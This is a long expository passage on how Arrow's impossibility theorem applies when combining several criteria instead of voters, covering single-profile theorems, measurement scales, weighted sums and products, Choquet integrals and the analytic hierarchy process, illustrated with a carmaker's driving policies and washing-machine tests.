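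A similar dispute concerns how scientists combine different kinds of evidence. Stegenga argued in 2013 that Arrow's theorem limits how they can do this. Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer replied in 2020 by appealing to confirmational holism, the view that evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis only in combination with other assumptions. Holism is usually seen as a source of trouble because a failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong, a difficulty known as the Duhem problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cresto and Tajer argue that holism also restricts the domain in a way that blocks Stegenga's argument. Their reply is most convincing when scientists interpret one kind of evidence in the light of another. It seems weaker for two methods that share few assumptions, since their results could conflict in almost any way.

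### An impossibility from a single profile

If every criterion can rank the alternatives in only one way, there is only one profile, and independence has no effect because it compares the results for different profiles. But in 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems for a single profile. They replaced independence with *neutrality*, which requires that if x compares with y on each criterion just as z compares with w, the rule orders x and y in the same way as z and w.

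This can lead to a contradiction, for example when we add to the engineers' table a policy E that is slightly worse than A on every criterion.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | A | E | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A | E |
| Safety | C | A | E | B |

Suppose the rule is neutral and treats the three criteria alike. All two-to-one comparisons must then have the same outcome. If the alternative with two criteria in its favor wins, the result is the engineers' cycle again. If the alternative with one criterion in its favor wins, the cycle is reversed. The only other possibility is a tie, but then A ties with B and B ties with E, so A must tie with E, even though A is better on all three criteria. No ranking of the four policies meets these requirements, and the argument uses only one profile.

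The general theorems show that one criterion is a dictator, without assuming that the rule treats the criteria alike. Morreau proves a version for any finite number of criteria, assuming weak Pareto, neutrality and a *rich* domain. A domain is rich if, for every way the criteria could rank three items, some admissible profile contains three alternatives ranked that way. Arrow's theorem requires the same alternatives to be ranked differently in different profiles, but here the variety of rankings can come from having many alternatives.

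With three criteria, a single profile would need at least fifteen alternatives to contain all 2,197 ways the criteria can rank three items, because fourteen alternatives give only 14 × 13 × 12 = 2,184 ordered triples. Morreau constructs a rich domain in his model with twelve theories and 52 sets of data, but leaves open whether real science has one.

Neutrality is controversial, and the economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed it as a condition on social choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice is whether to take money from Peter and give it to Paul. Each man always prefers to have more for himself, so their preferences are the same whether Peter is rich and Paul is poor or the reverse, and neutrality requires the same answer in both cases. This objection has less force when neutrality is applied to criteria, because if it matters who is poor, one can add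 poverty to the list of criteria.

The size of each lead is a bigger problem. Policy A may be much safer than B but slightly slower, while C is slightly safer than D but much slower. If the policies in each pair are equally comfortable, neutrality requires the same verdict on both pairs. Arrow's independence condition doesn't require this, because it lets a rule give the criteria different weights for different pairs. But someone who has only the rankings can't tell which leads are large, and would need another reason to treat the pairs differently. Morreau thinks there can be such reasons, since fit and simplicity may deserve different weights in ecology and in physics. Within one field, he expects a principled rule to treat similar cases alike.

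### One rule for many sets of alternatives

A consumer magazine may publish a rule for combining test results and then apply it to new washing machines every year. Each machine's noise and water use may be fixed, but the magazine does not know in advance how next year's machines will compare, so unrestricted domain seems reasonable again.

One way to make the idea precise is to treat A, B and C as labels that belong to different machines each year. Morreau and Okasha reject this reading of Arrow, whose alternatives are the same in every profile. Morreau points out that this reading also changes the independence condition. If a label can be attached to any machine, the rule has to be consistent across all the pairs of machines the labels might refer to, a requirement known as neutrality.

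The magazine still faces the problem, however one reads Arrow. It cannot give special treatment to a machine it has not seen, so its rule will normally be neutral. If the machines can also occur in any pattern, the domain is rich. By Morreau's theorem, committing to one rule for unseen alternatives can then bring the impossibility back, even when every individual ranking is fixed. The magazine may be able to avoid the problem if it knows that some patterns will not occur, for example because quieter machines always use more water.

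### Engineering design

Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, claimed that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design, on the grounds that combining criteria is fundamentally different from combining the preferences of different people. Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that the theorem applies in full to design decisions with several criteria, and thought that common design methods confuse two different problems.

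Both sides agree that engineers compare designs on several criteria and want an overall result, but they disagree about whether it matters that criteria are not people. Arrow's proof uses only lists of rankings and the five conditions, so it holds whether the rankings come from people or criteria. A design problem avoids the theorem only if it breaks one of the conditions or supplies more information than rankings.

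Many design problems do provide more information than rankings. Suppose engineers want a bracket that is light and stiff. They can measure weight in grams and decide how many extra grams they would accept for a given gain in stiffness. A method that uses this exchange rate is outside the scope of Arrow's theorem, which supports Scott and Antonsson. But Franssen is right that any method that uses only a ranking on each criterion faces the same difficulty as an election. Teams of engineers may also disagree about the exchange rate, and combining their preferences is then an ordinary problem of social choice.

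### Weak Pareto and missing criteria

Weak Pareto seems the hardest condition to reject, but there are apparent counterexamples. Policy A might be better than B on comfort, speed and safety but still be the worse choice because it costs ten times as much. Two features that are advantages separately might also be a drawback in combination. For instance, quick acceleration and light steering may both be pleasant, but a car with both is hard to control.

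The usual reply is that the list of criteria is incomplete. Once the carmaker adds price or ease of control, A is no longer ahead on every criterion. This is fair, but it makes weak Pareto less useful. If people add a criterion whenever the condition gives the wrong answer, it can never be shown to be wrong, and it settles fewer comparisons as the list grows. For k unrelated criteria without ties, the chance that one of two alternatives is ahead on all of them is 2^(1 − k), which is one in four for three criteria and one in sixteen for five.

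### Strict priority for one criterion

A dictator is unfair to the other voters. Criteria such as comfort and speed can't be treated unfairly, so the objection to a dictator criterion has to be that it leads to bad choices. The main candidate for a legitimate dictator is the first criterion in a *lexical order*, such as safety in the earlier rule that ranked policies by safety and used comfort only to break ties.

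Strict priority for safety is extreme if taken literally. A policy of driving at walking pace would beat a normal one if it were even slightly safer. With precise enough measurements, two policies would almost never be equally safe, so comfort would almost never affect the ranking. A carmaker who would accept a tiny extra risk for a large gain in comfort does not give safety strict priority.

Ignoring small differences in safety turns the rule into one of Tversky's lexicographic semiorders, which can produce cycles. The carmaker can avoid cycles by setting a minimum standard, ranking all the policies that meet it above all those that fail it, and treating the policies within each group as equally safe. Meeting the standard is then a dictator criterion, and there is nothing obviously wrong with it. However, the carmaker still has to choose among the policies that pass. If there are at least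 three of them and several criteria remain, the original problem returns.

A lexical order of all the criteria solves the problem, but someone has to decide which criterion comes second, third and so on. Okasha raises this difficulty for scientists who give priority to fit, since it is unclear whether simplicity or scope should break ties. Lexical hierarchies also have defenders. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* shows that when people's preferences have several dimensions, any procedure that satisfies Arrow-type conditions makes one dimension dominant. It then introduces lexical hierarchies of dimensions as a class of possible procedures.

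Okasha's more important objection is that measurements contain errors. A theory with many adjustable parameters can fit the errors in the data, and will then predict new data less well than a simpler theory. So even a scientist who cares only about accuracy should give some weight to simplicity. The same problem can arise with safety. If A had three collisions in a simulated test and B had four, the difference may be due to chance, but strict priority for safety would still let that difference outweigh any difference in comfort. Giving actual safety strict priority might be defensible, but the carmaker can only rank the policies by measured safety.

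### What a third alternative can reveal

Independence requires a rule to ignore all other alternatives when it orders any two. Gerry Mackie objected that this excludes more than the word "irrelevant" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether voters as a group preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush in the 2000 presidential election. It seems right to ignore what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, but the condition also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

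With criteria, a third alternative can indicate the size of a lead. Suppose the consumer magazine picks 100 washing machines at random from those on sale and ranks them on noise and water use. Machine X is 5th on noise and 43rd on water use, while Y is 80th on noise and 40th on water use. There are 74 machines between them on noise but only two on water use, which suggests that X's lead on noise is far more significant than Y's lead on water use. Independence prevents the magazine from using this information. The rule must order X and Y as it would if X were one place ahead on noise and Y ninety places ahead on water use.

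This is a strong case against independence, but it depends on how the magazine picked the machines. If a manufacturer could enter seventy near-copies of one model, it could widen the gap between X and Y without changing either machine. Voting theorists value independence partly because rules that violate it let voters gain by misreporting their preferences. Criteria cannot misreport anything, but people who choose the alternatives can manipulate the result in a similar way. Differences in place can also mislead without any manipulation, since 74 machines may all fall within a single decibel of each other. If the magazine knows the actual noise levels and water use, it has less reason to look at the other machines to compare X and Y.

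### Leaving some pairs unranked

Some criteria do not rank every pair of alternatives. For example, one theory has more scope than another if it has all the other's consequences and some more, but often each theory has consequences the other lacks. Okasha notes that treating such pairs as ties does not avoid the impossibility. Arrow's theorem still holds if ties on the individual criteria are not transitive.

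The overall result can also leave pairs unranked. The simplest such rule places x above y if x is ahead on every criterion, and otherwise does not rank them. This rule fails only the completeness requirement. It works for every profile, never produces a cycle, satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and has no dictator criterion.

Leaving a pair unranked is different from declaring a tie. In the table with policy E, declaring A and E both tied with B implied that A and E were tied. If A and E are instead both unranked against B, nothing follows about how they compare, so A can rank above E, as it should. Everyday comparisons often seem to have such gaps. Whether one person is healthier than another depends on several dimensions, so "healthy" is a multidimensional adjective in the sense of D'Ambrosio and Hedden's *Multidimensional Adjectives* (2023). A marathon runner with asthma may be neither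 healthier nor less healthy than someone with good lungs and a weak heart, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

However, the unanimity rule ranks few pairs, and it ranks none in the engineers' original table. A better rule cannot do much more while keeping the other conditions. The earlier proof about oligarchies used only the transitivity of strict preference, so it also applies to rules that leave pairs unranked. Any such rule that meets the other conditions gives a veto either to every criterion or to only some of them.

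Gaps can also lead to a bad outcome when someone makes several choices in a row. A carmaker might replace A with B, because the two are unranked, and later replace B with E for the same reason, even though E is worse than A on every criterion. The carmaker could prevent this by keeping a record of past options and refusing anything worse than one of them, but a rule based only on the current pair cannot prevent it.

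A carmaker who needs only one policy may not care about a complete ranking, but Okasha points out that asking only for the best alternatives does not reliably avoid the problem. Theorists have proved results like Arrow's for rules that choose from every possible set of alternatives, provided the choices are suitably consistent with one another. Someone who chooses once from one set can ignore this consistency requirement but still needs a way to choose among the unranked alternatives.

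### When each condition applies

| Condition | Applies to a problem with several criteria when | Can reasonably be dropped when |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | People must fix the rule before they know the rankings, and any combination could occur. For a rule used on many sets of alternatives, neutrality and richness can have the same effect. | Some rankings are already known, or links between the criteria exclude the profiles that cause trouble. |
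| Ordering | The user needs a full ranking, or the sequence of comparisons must not affect the choice. | A shortlist is enough, and the user has another way to choose from it. |
| Weak Pareto | The list of criteria covers everything that matters, including how features work in combination. | The list leaves out something important and nobody can add it. |
| Independence | The alternatives are few or chosen by someone with an interest in the result, or direct measurements show how large each lead is. | The alternatives are a representative sample, and their places are the best evidence of how large each lead is. |
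| No dictator criterion | A large enough gain on other criteria could outweigh a small loss on any one of them, or measurements of the leading criterion are noisy. | One criterion is a minimum standard, or really does have strict priority and can be measured reliably. |

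## Scales, trade-offs and interacting criteria

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that combine rankings, but a carmaker usually also has measurements from test drives, such as minutes, decibels and hard stops per hour. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to numerical scores. For criteria, this means that criterion i gives each alternative x a score uᵢ(x), and an aggregation rule turns all the scores into a ranking. Arrow's conditions need only small changes of wording. Independence, for example, requires that the combined order of x and y depend only on the scores of x and y.

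Scores can contain less information than they seem to. If a passenger rates comfort from 1 to 5, the step from 1 to 2 may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5, and the ratings may then provide little more than a ranking. Sen specifies which changes to the numbers preserve the information, and requires the rule to give the same ranking before and after any such change.

### Rescaling the scores of three policies

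Suppose policy A scores 1 on comfort and 0 on speed, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.7 and 0.6. If the carmaker adds the scores with equal weights, C is best with 1.3, against 1 for each of the others. If the carmaker first multiplies the comfort scores by three, as in converting yards to feet, A has 3, C has 2.7 and B has 1, so A is best, although the cars drive as before. C is best only if the multiplier is between 4/7 and 2, with B best below that range and A best above it.

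Other rules react to other changes. The table gives the best policy under three rules.

| Change to the scores | Highest sum | Highest worst score | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | C | C |
| Multiply comfort by 3 | A | C | C |
| Add 2 to speed | C | A | A |
| Square every score | A and B tie | C | C |

Adding 2 to speed cannot affect the ranking by sums, because every policy gains the same amount. Tripling comfort triples every product, so it cannot affect the ranking by products. Squaring keeps all these scores in the same order, across criteria as well as within them, so it cannot affect the ranking by worst scores. Tripling comfort can affect the ranking by worst scores, though it doesn't here. A policy with 0.5 on comfort and 0.9 on speed would have a worst score of 0.5 before the tripling, losing to C's 0.6, and 0.9 after it, beating C's 0.6.

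Which rules are available therefore depends on which changes are harmless. These are the main cases, assuming that the rule meets Arrow's other conditions.

| Harmless changes | A statement that still makes sense | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing function, which may differ between criteria | A is more comfortable than B. | Only rules with a dictator criterion |
| aᵢu + bᵢ, with a separate unit and zero for each criterion | A's lead over B in comfort is twice B's lead over C in comfort. | Only rules with a dictator criterion |
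| One increasing function for all criteria | A is better on comfort than B is on speed. | Worst score, median score and similar rules |
| au + bᵢ, with a shared unit and separate zeros | A's lead over B in comfort is larger than B's lead over A in speed. | Weighted sums |
| au + b, with a shared unit and zero point | Both of the two previous statements. | Sums, worst scores and some mixtures of the two |
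| aᵢu, with all scores positive | A is twice as comfortable as B. | Weighted products |

Even a pass mark on each criterion is enough to avoid a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of a poverty measure that counts the people below a threshold and uses one fixed person's ranking to break ties. The carmaker could likewise count the criteria on which a policy fails and break ties by comfort.

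### Separate interval scales

On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, differences are meaningful but the unit and zero are arbitrary. Such a scale shows whether a lead is large or small compared with other leads on the same criterion. Sen proved in his 1970 book (Theorem 8\*2) that Arrow's impossibility remains despite this extra information. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) contrasts this result with comparisons of levels between people, which remove the impossibility even when they are only ordinal.

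Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why interval scales do not avoid Arrow's theorem. Comparing two differences on one criterion requires at least three alternatives, but independence allows the rule to use only two. Suppose x scores p and y scores q on a criterion, with p greater than q. We can turn these scores into any other pair p′ and q′ in the same order by multiplying by a = (p′ − q′)/(p − q) and adding b = p′ − ap. If every criterion has its own unit and zero, we can do this separately on each one. The rule can therefore use only which of the two alternatives is ahead on each criterion, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

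A common response to arbitrary units is to rescale each criterion so that the worst available alternative gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then add the scores. The result does not depend on the original units or zeros, but the method violates independence. Suppose a fourth policy, D, has the same scores as A. C then beats B by 1.3 to 1. If a new measurement raises D's comfort score to 2, the carmaker has to halve all the comfort scores to fit them between 0 and 1. C now has 0.35 + 0.6 = 0.95 and loses to B, which still has 1, even though only D's measurement changed.

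The method also counts the best available comfort and the best available speed as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with comparing people's well-being. If we count everyone who gets what they most want as equally well off, a person content with cheap food counts the same as someone satisfied only by caviar. Passengers may hardly feel the difference between the carmaker's most and least comfortable policies, but the method still gives it as much weight as the whole difference in speed.

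### A shared scale of grades

Instead of using numbers, the engineers could grade each policy on each criterion as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. Suppose they use the same grades for all three criteria in their original table.

| Policy | Comfort | Speed | Safety | Median grade | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | excellent | terrible | poor | poor | terrible |
| B | good | excellent | terrible | good | terrible |
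| C | acceptable | acceptable | excellent | acceptable | acceptable |

The rankings on each criterion are the same ones that produced a cycle, but the median grades rank the options B, C, A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking by median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades, when the number of criteria is odd and at least three. There is no dictator because the other criteria can outweigh any single one. If safety gives A a higher grade than B and every other criterion swaps those two grades, B has the higher median. The same argument works for any other criterion.

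Ranking by median grade puts B first despite its terrible safety, and would do so even if its safety were graded lower still. It can also leave two alternatives tied when one is better on one criterion and equal on the rest. Ranking by worst grade puts C first, but it lets a small improvement on the weakest criterion outweigh any losses on the others, as long as their grades stay above the weakest one.

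If the shared scale allows only comparisons of level, then according to Roberts, every rule that meets the conditions ranks each alternative by just one of its scores. If the rule also treats the criteria alike, that score is always in the same position when the scores are sorted, such as the lowest or the middle. If low scores must also count for at least as much as high ones, the rule can use only the lowest. A variant, *leximin*, breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on.

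Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed median grading into a voting method, majority judgment, which uses more of the grades to separate candidates with the same median. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) claims that this method avoids both Condorcet's and Arrow's paradoxes. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) applies grading to the choice between scientific theories. A scientist grades every theory on every criterion using the same scale, and the criteria may have unequal weights. Averaging these grades would be meaningless because the scale has an order but no units. A weighted median avoids this problem because it only requires sorting the grades and finding the point with half the weight on either side.

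All of this assumes that a grade means the same thing wherever it appears. *Grading in Groups* (Morreau, 2016) describes two job candidates who each take two tests, one graded by Mr. Easy and the other by Ms. Measly. Easy gives a B for 60 per cent, while Measly requires 85 per cent for a B and gives a D for scores up to 65. Jack gets two Bs, with 63 per cent from Easy and 88 from Measly. Jill gets a B from Easy with 89 per cent and a D from Measly with 64. Jack has the better grades, but Jill has the higher average score.

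Morreau also proves a general result for cases where nobody knows where any grader draws the lines between grades. Two sets of grades that rank the items in the same way are then compatible with exactly the same underlying opinions, so the grades provide no more information than rankings. If there are at least three items and the graders might rank them in any way, a grading rule that always gives a complete result, satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator will sometimes misrepresent the opinions behind the grades. This holds for any way of combining those opinions that satisfies independence. Morreau compares the theorem to Sen's result on interval scales, but notes that the two cases differ in practice because committees can bring their thresholds together with worked examples, checklists and practice sessions.

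That remedy is less straightforward with criteria. Two examiners can mark the same essay and find out that one of them is stricter. But engineers who grade comfort and engineers who grade speed are assessing different things. A test drive can't show whether a "good" ride is as good as a "good" journey time, so someone has to decide. *Supergrading* (Morreau 2020) shows that differing standards can sometimes help a group of graders. If one examiner separates passes from fails at 60 per cent and another at 80, their grades together distinguish three levels of work. This doesn't remove the difficulty with criteria, however, because it works when both examiners assess the same quality.

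### Shared units and weighted sums

With a shared unit, the carmaker can compare a lead in comfort with a lead in speed, even if the two scales have unrelated zero points. Every rule that remains then ranks by a weighted sum of scores, though the rules may break ties differently. Roberts credits this result to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who published it in 1977.

The main idea of the proof is short. Assume that the rule uses only the scores and ignores the names of the alternatives. Adding a constant to one criterion's scores makes no difference, so only the leads dᵢ = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) can matter. If the leads d put x ahead of y and the leads e put y ahead of z, then by transitivity the leads d + e put x ahead of z. Changing the shared unit multiplies every lead by the same positive number, so doubling all the leads cannot change the result. The lists of leads with which x wins therefore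 form a cone, and those with which x loses form its mirror image. A flat boundary separates the two, with an equation of the form

w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ = 0.

The numbers w₁ to wₖ are the weights. Weak Pareto ensures that none of them is negative.

The carmaker does not always need an exact exchange rate between the criteria. Sen makes the same point about comparing people's gains and losses. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't put everyone's gains and losses on a precise common scale. Similarly, a carmaker who is sure that a unit of comfort is worth between 4/7 of a unit of speed and two units can choose C as the best of the three policies.

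### Ratios and products

Some measurements have a natural zero but an arbitrary unit, as distance does. On such a ratio scale it makes sense to call one score twice another. If all scores are positive, the carmaker can multiply a policy's scores together, because changing the unit of one criterion multiplies every policy's product by the same factor. Criteria can also have different weights, which then appear as exponents:

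u₁(x)^w₁ × … × uₖ(x)^wₖ.

Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, prove that weighted products are the only continuous rules that satisfy weak Pareto and keep the same ranking when the unit of each criterion is changed separately. Continuity means that tiny changes in the scores cannot reverse a strict preference. The product avoids a dictator because percentage changes have no units. With equal weights, doubling one score offsets halving another, whatever the two criteria measure. John Nash used the same product to solve bargaining problems.

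The method fails when scores can be negative, for instance when they record gains and losses compared with the current policy. Weymark and Tsui show that one criterion then becomes a dictator again, and *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof. With two criteria, we can compare a gain on the first and a loss on the second with no change. We can turn any such combination into any other by changing the units, which leaves zero unchanged. So either every such combination is better than no change or every one is worse. If they are all better, any gain on the first criterion, however small, outweighs any loss on the second. The same argument applies to a loss on the first and a gain on the second.

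The remaining possibility to rule out is that both kinds of combination are worse than no change. If they were, a loss on one criterion alone would also be worse than no change. By continuity, (0, −1) would be worse than (−δ, 0) for some small δ, and (−δ, 0) would be worse than (0, −ε) for some even smaller ε. But multiplying the second criterion by ε turns the first comparison into (0, −ε) being worse than (−δ, 0), which contradicts the second. One criterion therefore determines whether a combination is better than no change, and Nebel extends this to every other comparison.

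Multiplying scores also fails to distinguish some policies when a score is zero. A policy with scores (1, 0) has the same product as one with (0, 0), although it is better on one criterion and equal on the other. Weymark and Tsui show in the same article that no continuous rule works if scores can be zero and the rule must rank the first policy higher in such cases.

### One person's trade-offs

Arrow doubted that anyone could add up the utilities of different people. With criteria, one person can often supply the missing comparison by saying how much of one thing they would give up for another. This is the basis of the *additive value function*, a standard tool of multiple-criteria decision analysis. It has the form

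V(x) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₖ(xₖ),

where x₁ might be journey time in minutes and v₁ converts minutes into value. A person prefers the alternative with the higher V. Unlike a weighted sum of raw measurements, V can take account of a tenth minute of delay being worse than the first.

Preferences can be represented by an additive value function only if they satisfy *preferential independence*. A set of criteria is preferentially independent of the others if, when alternatives differ only on that set, the person's preferences between them do not depend on the shared levels of the other criteria. Suppose a passenger would accept four extra minutes for a smoother ride in a quiet car, where they can read, but only one minute in a noisy car, where they cannot. Time and smoothness are then not preferentially independent of noise. Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that for three or more criteria that all affect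 the person's preferences, a continuous ranking has an additive value function exactly when every set of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest. With two criteria, a further consistency condition is necessary.

To find the functions, an analyst asks the passenger to match alternatives. Suppose one policy takes 30 minutes for a trip and brakes hard six times. The analyst asks how long a trip with only two hard stops would have to take for the passenger to be indifferent between the two, with everything else held fixed. Suppose the answer is 34 minutes. The analyst then repeats the question starting from 34 minutes and six hard stops, and the answer is 37. Avoiding the same four hard stops offsets both the delay from 30 to 34 minutes and the delay from 34 to 37, so the two delays are equally bad. If we call the value of avoiding those stops one unit, then 34 minutes is one unit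 worse than 30, and 37 minutes is two units worse than 30.

Minutes and hard stops now have a shared unit. We can still multiply all the functions by the same positive number or add a different constant to each without changing the ranking, so the scores allow weighted sums. But the overall preferences come partly from the passenger, who made some overall comparisons that the additive function extends to other pairs. A second passenger may give different answers, and combining the two sets of answers again raises the question of comparability between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when several people each have several dimensions of welfare, compelling rules require comparability across both people and dimensions.

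### What a weight means

The ratio of two weights in a weighted sum is an exchange rate between the two criteria. If journey time in minutes and hard stops both have a weight of one, avoiding a hard stop is worth a minute of delay. If the carmaker records time in hours instead, the weight on time must be 60 to keep the same exchange rate. Leaving it at one would mean accepting an hour's delay to avoid one hard stop.

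The carmaker therefore can't choose a policy just by deciding that comfort and speed are equally important. With equal weights, C was best under the first set of scores and A was best under the second. To keep the same exchange rate after tripling the comfort scores, the carmaker has to divide the weight on comfort by three. Someone who says that safety is twice as important as comfort has to specify the amounts of safety and comfort being compared.

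Analysts often scale each criterion by its range, so that its weight measures the value of going from the worst level to the best. To find these weights, they can ask a person to imagine an alternative at the worst level on every criterion, then say which criterion they would most want to raise to its best level and how much less the other improvements would be worth. The weights depend on the range. Suppose the policies vary between two and six hard stops, each stop is equally bad, and the carmaker then drops every policy with more than four. The full range is now worth half as much, so the weight must fall by half relative to the others, even though nobody's preferences have changed. For the same reason, a person can care more about safety than anything else and rightly give it almost no weight when all the alternatives are about equally safe.

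### Criteria that interact

Some reasonable compromises can never win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose C scores 0.4 on both comfort and speed, while A still has (1, 0) and B has (0, 1). If the weights add up to one, C's total is always 0.4, but A or B gets at least 0.5 because at least one weight is a half or more. A passenger who finds a trip nearly useless if it is either very slow or very uncomfortable might still prefer C.

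We can represent such preferences by giving a weight to every set of criteria, not just each criterion. Game theory does the same with coalitions of players, who can achieve more or less together than separately. A *capacity* μ assigns these weights so that the empty set gets 0, the set of all criteria gets 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its weight. We can read μ(S) as the overall score of an alternative with a perfect 1 on every criterion in S and 0 on the rest.

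The *Choquet integral*, after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, extends this to all other scores. Start with the lowest score, and multiply it by the weight of all the criteria together. Take the step up to the next-lowest score and multiply it by the weight of the set of criteria that reach that level. Continue to the highest score and add the results. With the scores in increasing order, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₖ, and Sⱼ for the set of criteria that account for sⱼ and the scores after it, the total is

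s₁μ(S₁) + (s₂ − s₁)μ(S₂) + … + (sₖ − sₖ₋₁)μ(Sₖ).

Suppose comfort and speed each have a weight of 0.3 alone and 1 together. If a policy scores 0.8 on one and 0.4 on the other, the 0.4 it reaches on both gets weight 1 and the extra 0.4 on one gets weight 0.3, for an overall score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.52. A policy that scores 0.6 on both has the same average but ranks higher, with an overall score of 0.6. With these weights, the overall score is always the average minus one fifth of the gap between the two scores.

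The Choquet integral is an ordinary weighted sum if the weight of every set is the sum of its members' weights. Several of the earlier rules are also special cases of it. If every set except the full one has a weight of 0, the integral equals the worst of the scores. If the number of criteria is odd, and every set containing more than half of them has a weight of 1 while the others have a weight of 0, it equals the median.

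How much a criterion matters can depend on the others, so no single entry in the capacity gives its importance. The usual summary is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players. A criterion's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the weight of the set when the criteria are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, comfort adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5, and so is that of speed. A plain average with these same weights ranks the two policies equal, so the Shapley values alone do not determine the ranking.

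A capacity can also prevent double counting. Suppose the criteria are average speed, journey time and comfort, and the first two measure almost the same thing. With equal weights, being quick counts for two thirds of the total. The carmaker could instead give each criterion a weight of 0.5 on its own, give speed and time together a weight of 0.5, and give comfort plus at least one of the other two a weight of 1. The Shapley values are then 0.25 for speed, 0.25 for time and 0.5 for comfort.

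This capacity violates preferential independence, as it should. For example, one policy scores 1 on speed and 0 on comfort, and another scores 0 on speed and 0.5 on comfort. If both score 0 on journey time, the first has the higher overall score, 0.5 to 0.25. If both score 1 on journey time, speed adds nothing, and the second is ahead, 0.75 to 0.5.

A capacity still cannot represent two good features that are a drawback in combination, such as quick acceleration and light steering, because it cannot give the pair a lower weight than either feature alone.

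The Choquet integral also requires scores to be more comparable across criteria than a weighted sum does, because it puts scores from different criteria in order. If we add 0.4 to the second score of both policies in the first example, their scores become (0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, 1), with totals of 0.8 and 0.72. This reverses their ranking, although the same change would not affect the ranking under any weighted sum. The ranking is guaranteed to survive a change of unit or zero only if the same change is made to every criterion.

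That requirement limits how a rule can respond to imbalance. In Roberts's example, a rule treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. If the criteria share a scale on which only the unit and zero are arbitrary, the rule must also treat (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equal to both, so it cannot demand proportionally more compensation as the imbalance grows. A Choquet integral that gives each of two criteria a weight of one third on its own produces these ties. With three or more criteria, a theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows only leximin and rules that rank by the plain sum but may break ties. The theorem assumes, among other things, that all criteria count equally and that a criterion has no effect if all the alternatives tie on it. Choquet integrals that reward balance must violate the second assumption.

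The main drawback is the number of weights that someone has to supply. With k criteria there are 2ᵏ − 2, one for each set of criteria except the empty set and the full set, whose weights are fixed. A common compromise allows interactions only between pairs of criteria.

| Number of criteria | Free values in a weighted sum | With interactions between pairs only | With any capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
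| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 |

Asking people for these values directly is hard, because each corresponds to an alternative that is perfect on some criteria and terrible on all the others. Estimating them from overall comparisons takes a lot of data. The driving study by Bhatia and colleagues had five criteria, and its five basic policies form only ten pairs. Ten overall comparisons could be enough to estimate the four free values of a weighted sum, but not the 14 of a model that also allows interactions between pairs of criteria.

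## Ranking methods that compare criterion by criterion

In several widely used methods of decision analysis, people only have to say how two alternatives compare on one criterion at a time and how much each criterion matters. They don't have to give a weight to every possible set of criteria, which few people could do. The analytic hierarchy process turns these comparisons into scores and adds them up. Outranking methods such as ELECTRE and PROMETHEE take each pair of alternatives and weigh the criteria that favor one against the criteria that favor the other.

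### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty introduced the analytic hierarchy process in 1977. For each criterion, a person says how many times better one alternative is than another, normally on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose a passenger finds policy A twice as comfortable as B, B twice as comfortable as C, and A eight times as comfortable as C. These ratios go into a matrix M, where mᵢⱼ is how many times better i is than j. The entry mⱼᵢ is the reciprocal of mᵢⱼ, so the entry for B against A is 1/2.

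The answers are *consistent* if mᵢₖ = mᵢⱼmⱼₖ for every three alternatives. The passenger's answers are not, because two times two is four, not eight. With consistent answers there are numbers w, called *priorities*, whose ratios match every answer exactly. In other cases Saaty uses the principal eigenvector of the matrix, which solves

Mw = λw

for the largest possible λ. Each alternative's priority is then proportional to the sum of its ratios against all the alternatives, with each ratio multiplied by the other alternative's priority. The passenger's answers give A 0.64, B 0.26 and C 0.10.

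With n alternatives, λ equals n if the answers are consistent and is larger otherwise. Saaty's *consistency ratio* is (λ − n)/(n − 1) divided by the average of the same quantity for random matrices of that size, and the usual limit is 0.10. The passenger's ratio is about 0.05. If the passenger had instead found A twice as good as B, B twice as good as C and C twice as good as A, the ratio would have been about 0.43. The scale itself can cause inconsistency, since someone who answers 5 and then 3 would need a 15 to be consistent. Holder (1990), in *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, suggested a multiplicative scale for the judgments.

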